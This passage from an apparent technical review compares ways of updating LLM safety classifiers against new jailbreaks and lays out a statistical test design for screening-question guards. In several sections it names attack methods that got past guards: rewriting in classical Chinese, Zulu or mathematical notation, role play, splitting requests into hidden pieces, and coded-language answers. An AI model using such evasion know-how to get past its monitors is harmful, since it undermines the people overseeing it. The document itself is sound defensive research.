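This method flagged 95.5% of 1,050 disguised prompts as unfamiliar at its best setting, with a precision of 96.8%. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. The test didn't include harmless computer code or harmless questions in Zulu, which would probably look unfamiliar too. A person still has to decide whether an unfamiliar prompt is harmful.

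*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, a paper co-written by staff of the security company Sangfor, tested AdaptiveGuard on two new harms expressed in ordinary language. AdaptiveGuard's detector never flagged them, so the guard never learned to block them.

Sangfor's system measures how much a prompt differs in meaning from the ten most similar training prompts. It alerts the security staff only when at least 30 unfamiliar prompts form a cluster, and the staff decide whether the cluster is harmful. They also collect new attacks from customers, internal tests, research papers and forums. The team says it learns mainly from customers which kinds of harm the guard doesn't cover, so giving users an easy way to report problems may be as useful as detecting unfamiliar prompts.

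### Small updates from a few examples

Once AdaptiveGuard has found unfamiliar prompts, it learns from them one at a time by adjusting a small set of added weights. Yang and colleagues updated the guard this way for ten attacks and tested it on 50 other prompts from each. It reached its best recall after 2 to 38 updates, with a median of 2. Llama Guard, updated the same way, needed a median of 4. Encoded prompts and Zulu translations generally needed the most updates.

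Prompts from the same attack often share most of their text, so a guard that learned an attack from two examples may have learned only to recognize that text. Every prompt in the updates was also unsafe, so the guard could have improved simply by blocking more. The researchers didn't test harmless prompts in the same disguises.

The updates barely changed how well the guard handled ordinary prompts. Its F1 on the 954 ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%, never moving by more than 0.4 points. The larger Llama Guard ended at 80%, but a guard that blocked everything would also score 80%, because 640 of these prompts are unsafe.

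This may explain what happened when the researchers updated all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of a small set. The guard caught every disguised prompt, but its F1 on ordinary prompts was between 80.0% and 80.1% after each of the ten attacks, probably because it had learned to block nearly everything. Updating only a few added weights seems to have prevented this.

In a final test, Yang and colleagues trained one copy of the guard on all ten attacks in sequence, and it caught 100% of the test prompts for each. They conclude that the guard still catches earlier attacks after learning new ones. But as they describe the test, they measured the detection rate for each attack right after training on it. Checking their conclusion would require testing all ten attacks again at the end.

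### Retraining on everything

Sangfor avoids forgetting by training a new guard from the same base model in each round, using the data from all earlier rounds. This takes more compute than a small update, but a failed version does not affect the next one. The training set began with about 200,000 records, and each of the six published rounds added only roughly 2,000 to 2,800.

A round begins when the security staff confirm a threat. They describe what counts as harmful and what doesn't, and attach at least 30 examples. The rest is mostly automatic:

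1. Language models write about 4,000 new training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless.
2. A language model checks each label, using instructions based on the staff's description.
3. The current guard judges each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the guard got wrong or was unsure about, and some of those it got right.
4. The system trains a new guard on all the data and tests it.

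When a disguise is new, the harmless half includes harmless requests in the same disguise. When a harm is new, the harmless half consists of harmless prompts about the same topic. For example, if the harmful prompts ask for betting advice, the harmless ones include warnings about gambling.

The instructions in step 2 closely resemble a screening question about one harm. The team wrote them because a general question about harmfulness couldn't separate such similar texts. In effect, Sangfor uses a narrow question to check its training labels, then trains a small model to give those answers by itself. An operator with a good list of screening questions could do the same.

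Keeping some of the easy examples in step 3 improved the guard's results on gambling. With only the hard examples, its F1 was 90.1 and its false positive rate was 8.8%. Adding some easy ones raised F1 to 98.6 and lowered the false positive rate to 1.5%. Similarly, Piet and colleagues found that retraining on only the most uncertain examples worked less well than retraining on all of them.

The team published results for six threats that got past the guard between April and June 2026. Three are disguises and three are kinds of harm. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

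| Threat, in order of arrival | Just before its update | Just after its update | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

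The guard retained almost everything it had learned from earlier updates. Its final score on each threat was at most 0.6 points below its score just after the update for that threat, and its scores on six public benchmarks changed by −0.2 to +3.0 points. The first column of results probably makes the old versions look a little worse than they were, because the test sets consist largely of prompts that Sangfor's guard had misjudged in live traffic.

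Training on earlier attack families did little to prepare the guard for later ones. Its score on prompts disguised as mathematical notation rose only from 58.0 to 68.7 over the first five rounds, then jumped to 97.0 after it trained on them. Its scores on the other later threats rose by between 3 and 9 points before it trained on each one.

The team also recreated three published attacks that use the same kinds of disguise. These test sets contain no harmless prompts, which inflates F1, so the results are given here as recall. The final guard caught 89% of the classical Chinese attacks, up from 60% for the original guard, 94% of the role-play attacks, up from 70%, and 86% of the attacks in logical notation, up from 56%. The training therefore helped with more than Sangfor's own examples.

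A round took 16 to 24 hours on eight high-end graphics cards and about two hours of staff time. Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a less widely supported language because the language models that write the training data were weak in it.

### Deciding whether to release

Sangfor releases a new version if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and its F1 on every earlier threat has dropped by no more than 5 points from the previous version. If a version falls short, the system generates new training data when F1 on the new threat is below 90, and otherwise runs a corrective round of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts. After two failures, staff take over.

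A fixed rule like this is a good idea because it stops people from talking themselves into releasing a weak version. But F1 is a poor measure for it. The role-play test has 1,260 harmful and 643 harmless prompts. A guard that caught every harmful prompt but blocked 132 of the harmless ones would have an F1 of just over 95, so the rule would accept it despite a false positive rate of about 20%. The guard that Sangfor released had a false positive rate of only 1.7% on that test.

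The role-play case also shows that a respectable F1 score can hide the problem an update has to fix. The original guard had an F1 of 84, catching 97% of the harmful prompts but also blocking 67% of the harmless ones.

Another weakness of the limit on forgetting is that it compares each version only with the one before, so a guard could lose 4 points on an old threat in every round and still pass each time. Operators should compare the new version's score on each threat with the best earlier score, and set separate limits for recall and the false positive rate.

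### Turning written rules into training data

Sangfor's staff start from examples of an attack, while Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, starts from written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the list of rules a constitution. The list covers harmful topics, such as buying restricted chemicals, and related harmless ones, such as school chemistry. A language model writes prompts and responses for each topic, and the developers create more by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreaks. They then train one classifier on prompts and another on responses, adding a pool of harmless text to limit false positives.

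To cover a new harm, the developers add a rule and repeat the process. They tried this with a new set of rules on chemical weapons. The chat model alone refused 14% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the training data, and adding the classifiers raised this to over 95%. Extending written rules can therefore work well, at least if the developers also retrain the classifiers.

The researchers also tested a general chat model that had written instructions but no extra training. They ran it without examples, with step-by-step reasoning and with 32 examples. The trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than the chat model did in any of these three setups, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less to run. This is the closest comparison between screening questions and retraining, and it favours retraining. But the chat model wasn't answering a list of separate yes-or-no questions,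 so the result doesn't apply directly to QGuard.

False positives were the main weakness of the first version, which refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website. An improved version with the same rules refused about 1.7%, and the classifiers for chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Besides lengthening the list of harmless topics, the developers had reset the thresholds and varied the training data more, so nobody can tell how much the longer list contributed to the drop.

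Still, the idea is easy to borrow. The published QGuard questions cover only harm, but an operator could add questions about harmless purposes and let a "yes" lower the risk score. Attackers would try to get a "yes" to those questions, so the operator would need to test them carefully.

### When new rules can't fix the problem

In further tests, two kinds of attack got past the first Anthropic classifiers. One split a harmful request into pieces and hid them in a longer text. The other had the chat model answer in coded language that looked harmless without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fixed this mainly by having the new classifier judge the response together with the prompt. A new rule or screening question wouldn't have helped a classifier that couldn't read both.

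Using a larger model to read both the prompt and the response increased compute by half, so the researchers added a first stage that needs little compute. In the latest version, a probe reads the chat model's internal activations and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The table compares four systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it draws detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

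| System | Relative cost (%) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Live traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, prompt and response read separately | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Prompt and response read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| The same, with a smaller model screening first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Latest version, with the probe screening first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

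The drop in compute is large and well established. The gain in robustness is less certain because the testers found so few weaknesses. At the first system's rate, they would find 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different chat models, and the test questions changed. The refusal rate barely improved. It was 0.05% for the latest system and 0.073% for the earlier design in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, although they contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025.

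A question-based guard could use a similar first stage, asking one broad question about every prompt and the other 34 only if the answer suggests some risk. At Anthropic's rate of 5.5%, it would ask an average of about three questions per prompt instead of 35. A prompt that got past the broad question would never reach the others, so the operator would have to set a low threshold for the broad question.

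The researchers also found that errors were more independent between the probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers. An operator who wants a second check may therefore gain more from adding a different kind of detector than from asking the same model another question.

### Editing questions compared with retraining

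A new screening question can be in use within minutes, plus testing time. None of the retraining studies compares editing questions with its own method on the same new attack, so the first row of the table is inferred from how such guards work, not measured.

| Method | Time to respond | Data needed for a new attack | Forgetting | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or edit a question | Minutes, plus testing | Labelled prompts to reset the threshold | The model can't forget, but a stricter threshold can lower recall on old harms | Not measured |
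| Retrain weekly on the guard's own labels | Up to a week | None, after a month of human labels | Old data stay in the training set | Set to 0.1% or 1% in the tests |
| Update a few weights | Minutes | A few dozen examples | Little on ordinary prompts, not measured on old attacks | Not measured on harmless prompts in disguise |
| Retrain on all data, as Sangfor does | 16–24 hours | At least 30 examples, plus generated ones | Under 1 point over six rounds | 1.5% and 1.7% on two of the threats |
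| Turn new rules into training data | Not reported | Written rules, generated examples and harmless text | Not reported | 0.05% of live traffic refused by the latest version |

Updating a question-based guard can also make it miss old harms it used to catch. Adding a question doesn't change the model, but a longer list comes with stricter thresholds, which can lower recall on those harms. In the earlier example with ten questions, recall fell from 75% to 47%. The operator should therefore rerun the tests on old attacks after every edit.

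*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* argues that methods that edit rules or prompts can't keep up, because a new form of attack matches none of the existing rules. This contradicts the claim that QGuard's operator can keep it robust by varying its questions. Neither team tested whether such edits can keep up with new attacks. In its comparison, Sangfor ran other guards with their standard instructions and didn't give them a new rule for each threat.

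The objection is plausible for disguises such as mathematical notation, which the guard may fail to decode whatever question it is asked. It is much weaker for new kinds of harm, such as help with gambling, because a question can state the rule the guard lacks, particularly if the guard reads written policies well. Training a guard to judge paraphrases alike wouldn't supply that rule, since it doesn't teach the guard to recognize new kinds of harm.

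An operator can both add a screening question and retrain the guard. The question can block the most obvious examples of a new attack on the first day, while the slower retraining runs. After someone checks the prompts it catches, the operator can add them to the training data. Once the retrained guard passes its tests, the operator can remove the question if it no longer catches anything the guard misses.

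### Whether private questions would slow attackers

Attackers adapt to any guard that stays the same, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* states that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Lee and colleagues suggest keeping the screening questions private, but nobody seems to have tested this by comparing attackers who are given the questions with attackers who are not.

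Anthropic's tests offer some indirect evidence. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of their method from the published paper, but they described the system's architecture to the testers and told them which of their submitted answers were detailed enough. An estimated 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours on the prototype, and none of their reports answered all ten test questions in enough detail. So a guard can resist attacks well even if attackers know how it is built. But the prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which surely made it harder to get past.

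The later attacks suggest that secrecy has limited value. They exploited what the classifiers could read, which an attacker can discover by trial and error without seeing the rules. Experts outside the main testing programme also found ways to get the third of the four systems in the table to answer the whole set of test questions, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Keeping the screening questions private helps mainly against attacks tailored to their wording, and replacing the questions from time to time could break such attacks. Limiting attempts is likely to help more. Testers of the earlier Anthropic design needed about 53,000 attempts on average to find each serious weakness. Suspending accounts after repeated blocks makes that kind of search much slower, whether or not the questions are public, although attackers can open new accounts. The limit has to allow for false positives,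 or it will lock out legitimate users whose work often involves sensitive topics.

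## Designing a test of whether more questions help

A small team could test whether new screening questions help a guard catch later attacks, which no published study seems to have done. The team would need one open model, about 500 recent harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones. A longer list of questions may do better because it averages out noise, covers more harms, or draws on its writers' knowledge of recent attacks, so the team would have to compare more than two versions of the guard to separate these explanations.

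### Five versions of one guard

Every version uses the same general-purpose model, with no training in moderation. Only the questions differ.

| Version | What the team asks the model | Queries per input |
|---|---|---|
| Single question | Whether the prompt is harmful | 1 |
| Reworded question | The same question in ten wordings, with the answers averaged | 10 |
| Harm list | Ten questions, each about a different harm | 10 |
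| Updated list | The same ten, plus five written after reading recent attacks | 15 |
| Written policy | One question about a policy that states everything in the updated list | 1 |

The main comparison is between the harm list and the updated list, because it tests Lee and colleagues' claim about QGuard. The reworded question and the harm list both take ten queries, so comparing them shows whether asking about separate harms helps more than averaging the answers to one reworded question. Comparing the updated list with the written policy shows whether separate questions help enough to justify the extra queries.

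The updated list is longer than the harm list, and the extra length alone could help. To check this, the same people can write five extra questions before they read any recent attacks. If adding those to the harm list works just as well, knowing about the attacks made no difference.

The rest of the model's input has to stay the same, including the date if the software inserts one. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reran 786 successful jailbreak prompts against a small chat model under other dates, and a single plausible date change caused up to 32% of them to fail.

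### Setting the thresholds

The team runs all five versions on the same 10,000 harmless prompts from real users and sets each version's threshold so that it blocks 100 of them (1%). The team saves the questions and thresholds in a dated file before anyone opens the test data. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) calibrated seven detectors this way.

The two lists need an extra step, because their questions produce unlike scores. Suppose harmless prompts rarely score above 0.05 on the weapons question but often reach 0.4 on the hatred question. If the guard blocked prompts by their highest raw score, a suspicious 0.3 on weapons would count for less than an ordinary 0.4 on hatred. Ranks avoid this:

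1. For each question, find the share of calibration prompts that score at least as high as the new prompt.
2. Keep the smallest of these shares, which belongs to the most unusual answer.
3. Block the prompt if that share is below a cut-off, chosen so that the whole list blocks 1% of the calibration prompts.

With fifteen questions that make independent errors, the cut-off is only about 0.07%. The calibration set has to be large, since 0.07% of 1,000 prompts is less than one prompt.

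Allowing each question its own 1% false positive rate would make the longer list look better than it is. Karne found this with pairs of detectors, tested on 344 harmful requests that a chat model answered only when they were worded more softly. The best single detector missed 153 of them. The best pair, with each detector at its own 1% threshold, missed 108, but the pair's false positive rate was 1.8%, and a single detector at that rate missed 116. When Karne held the total rate at 1%, no pair that blocked requests flagged by either detector beat the best single detector.

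Even a correctly set threshold is only an estimate. If it blocks 10 of 1,000 calibration prompts, the true false positive rate will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 100 of 10,000, the range narrows to 0.8–1.2%. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a more cautious upper limit for m calibration prompts and a target rate q:

true rate ≤ q + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

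Here δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With δ at 5% and 10,000 prompts, the upper limit on the true rate is 2.4%. The limit is this loose because it covers every possible threshold at once.

Two problems can spoil the calibration. First, some prompts in the harmless set may be harmful. These use up part of the 1% that the guard may block, which makes the threshold too lenient. People should therefore read the highest-scoring prompts, without knowing which version flagged them, and remove the harmful ones. Second, scores can bunch together. Karne found that the 1% threshold for gpt-oss-safeguard was within 0.00000001 of the maximum score, and that between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from run to run. Using the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits instead of a rounded probability should reduce ties.

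### Ordering the data by date

The team could, for example, base the new questions on attacks that appeared between January and May, and test them on attack families that first appeared from June to September. The model should have finished its training before June, because otherwise its training data may include the test attacks. The calibration prompts should also come from the earlier months, and the test should include new harmless prompts from the later months.

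Testing on new harmful requests from the January–May families would show whether a question fixes the problem that prompted it, and testing on families from June onwards would show whether it also helps with attacks its writers hadn't seen. The second is the stricter test of whether the guard "remains robust", but both matter to an operator who expects to write a question for every new attack.

The test should include both new kinds of harm and new ways to disguise harmful prompts, as the six threats from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* do. Averaging the results across both could hide a large gain on one and no gain on the other.

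It also helps to record which harmful prompts the chat model behind the guard would answer, because a new question adds little protection if it catches only prompts the chat model already refuses. Karne rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness and sampled eight responses to each version from a chat model. Among the least explicit versions, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the requests that the chat model refused every time but only 4% of those the chat model answered at least once.

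### Comparing verdicts with McNemar's test

Every version judges the same prompts, so the team can compare verdicts prompt by prompt. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which two versions disagree:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of harmful prompts that only the updated list catches, and c is the number that only the harm list catches. If the two lists catch harmful prompts equally well, a prompt that only one list catches is equally likely to count towards b or c, and χ² exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

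*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) illustrates the test with two pairs of classifiers. The disagreements split 11 to 1 in the first pair and 25 to 15 in the second. The better classifier leads by ten cases in both pairs, but χ² is 8.3 for the first and 2.5 for the second, so only the first lead is larger than chance would readily explain.

A single attack family is likely to produce few disagreements, and *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test in that case. This version calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, but counts only half the probability of the observed split. In simulations in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), the mid-p and ordinary versions detected a real difference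 about 79% of the time, and the exact version 76%.

### How many prompts the test needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a rise in recall from 70% to 75%, and the two versions disagree on 15% of harmful prompts. The updated list must then catch 10% that the harm list misses and miss 5% that the harm list catches. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% level, the number of prompts is

n = (1.96 × √(p + q) + 0.84 × √(p + q − (p − q)²))² / (p − q)²

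With p = 0.10 and q = 0.05, this gives about 470 harmful prompts. A medical protocol, *Diagnostic and therapeutic yield of a patient-controlled portable EEG device*, reports 468 patients for the same proportions.

The number of prompts needed depends heavily on how often the versions disagree. At 10% disagreement the team needs about 310 prompts, and at 25% about 780. The team could estimate this rate with a small pilot on the older attacks. Without pairing, the test would take about 1,250 prompts for each version. Kotawala warns that users of some common calculators can easily get half the correct number, because they apply the correction for pairing to a formula meant for a single group. In one example they would plan for 515 prompts instead of 1,028.

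These figures apply to one comparison, which the team should name in advance. If the team gives all four planned comparisons equal weight (the fourth is the reworded question against the single one), it can use Holm's method to keep the total risk of a false discovery at 5%. The smallest p-value must then be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on. In the worst case, this requires about 670 prompts. *evalci* (2026) presents a free software library that applies this correction and calculates sample sizes.

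The number of harmless prompts has to be calculated separately. If a version blocks 10 of 1,000 fresh harmless prompts, the 95% interval for its false positive rate is roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. A sample of 1,000 is therefore enough to notice a serious problem, but not to show that two versions are equally good. Suppose each version blocks 1% of harmless prompts, and half of the prompts one blocks are also blocked by the other. Showing that the updated list blocks at most half a percentage point more than the harm list would then take about 3,700 harmless prompts, according to a formula in a dental trial protocol, *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*.

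With 10,000 calibration prompts, 4,000 fresh harmless ones and about 500 harmful ones, the experiment takes about 380,000 short queries. A 4-billion-parameter model should process them in a few hours on one modern graphics card. The team should report each version's average time per input, measured on the same hardware.

### Why paraphrases are not separate cases

The figure of 470 assumes that each prompt is an independent case. Five paraphrases of one request are not, because a guard that catches one will probably catch the others. To correct for this, the team multiplies the number of prompts by the design effect:

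design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of paraphrases per request, and r is the correlation, among paraphrases of the same request, of the difference between the two versions' verdicts. The next table shows the sample sizes that replace the 470 prompts if every request has five paraphrases.

| Correlation r | Design effect | Prompts needed | Different requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
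| 0.1 | 1.4 | 658 | 132 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1,410 | 282 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 2,162 | 433 |

Paraphrases help if r is low, but at r = 0.9 they save hardly any requests and require over four times as many labelled prompts. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on a reading test tripled after accounting for similar grouping, with many questions about each passage.

McNemar's test needs a correction too. If the team copied every prompt five times, a split of 25 to 15 would become 125 to 75, and χ² would rise from 2.5 to 12.5 without any new evidence. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes an adjusted test that avoids this:

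χ² = (Σ dₖ)² / Σ dₖ²

For request k, dₖ is the share of its paraphrases that only the updated list catches, minus the share that only the harm list catches. Copying the prompts leaves every dₖ unchanged, so χ² stays at 2.5. With one wording per request, the formula is the same as McNemar's.

The simplest solution is to use one wording per request in the main test and measure label flip rates separately. The requests also have to differ from one another. *Beyond AUROC* describes a published attack set in which every prompt made the same request with a different ending, and replaces it with a set of 850 different requests.

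Attack families create the same problem on a larger scale. For example, a test might have eight families with 60 prompts each. If r within a family is only 0.05, the design effect is almost 4, and the 480 prompts provide about as much evidence about attack families in general as 120 independent prompts would. The recall estimate for a single family is also rough, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way if recall is 70%.

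An easy check is to count the families in which the updated list does better. If the new questions made no difference, the list would do better in all six families, or worse in all six, only 3% of the time. With five families the chance is 6%, so even doing better in all five wouldn't meet the usual 5% standard. The team should therefore prefer more families to more prompts from each.

### Results that would mislead

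An apparent gain can come from a mistake in the experiment. Most of these mistakes leave signs that the team can look for.

| Mistake | What it does | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning thresholds on the test data | Inflates recall or F1 for the version the team tuned most | The gain shrinks or disappears at the saved thresholds |
| Using one threshold for unlike scores | Makes one version stricter than another | Recall and the false positive rate rise together |
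| Writing questions with the test attacks in view | Makes the updated list look better prepared than it was | Questions echo phrases from the test prompts, and the gain disappears on families dated after the saved file |
| Counting paraphrases as separate cases | Makes a small difference look certain | The p-value falls as paraphrases are added, though the number of requests stays the same |

Real changes in traffic can look like the second mistake. When Karne applied the thresholds from one source of harmless prompts to a second source, the detectors flagged 2.0–3.6% of its prompts instead of 1%. Resetting Qwen3Guard's threshold on the second source raised its misses from 245 to 330 of the 344 requests. If the versions' false positive rates differ on the fresh harmless prompts, the team should also reset every threshold on those prompts, report the resulting recall, and label this a second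 analysis.

### What each result would support

The team should decide beforehand how large a gain would justify the extra questions. If that is 5 points of recall, the results could support these decisions:

- **The updated list beats the harm list on later families, with no meaningful rise in false positives.** The operator should keep adding questions, and Lee and colleagues' claim would have direct support, at least for this model.
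- **It gains only on the families its writers had read about.** Questions then work as patches. They are worth adding after each attack, but won't prepare the guard for the next one.
- **It gains on new harms but not on new disguises.** The operator should write questions for the harms and retrain the guard, or decode the text, for the disguises.
- **The written policy does as well as the updated list.** One query is then enough, unless the operator needs the separate answers to find faulty rules.
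- **The reworded question does as well as both lists.** The benefit comes from averaging, so a few wordings of one question would be cheaper.
- **No version clearly beats the single question.** The operator should keep the single question and spend the effort on a better model or on retraining.

The last three decisions require evidence that any difference is small, and failing to find a difference is not enough. With 470 prompts and 15% disagreement, the margin of error on a difference in recall is about 3.5 points. If the team observed a gain of 2 points, the true effect could be anything from a slight loss to a gain of more than 5 points, so the team would need more prompts before dropping the extra questions. A second model would also be worth testing before generalizing from the result, since the team could reuse all the questions and labels.
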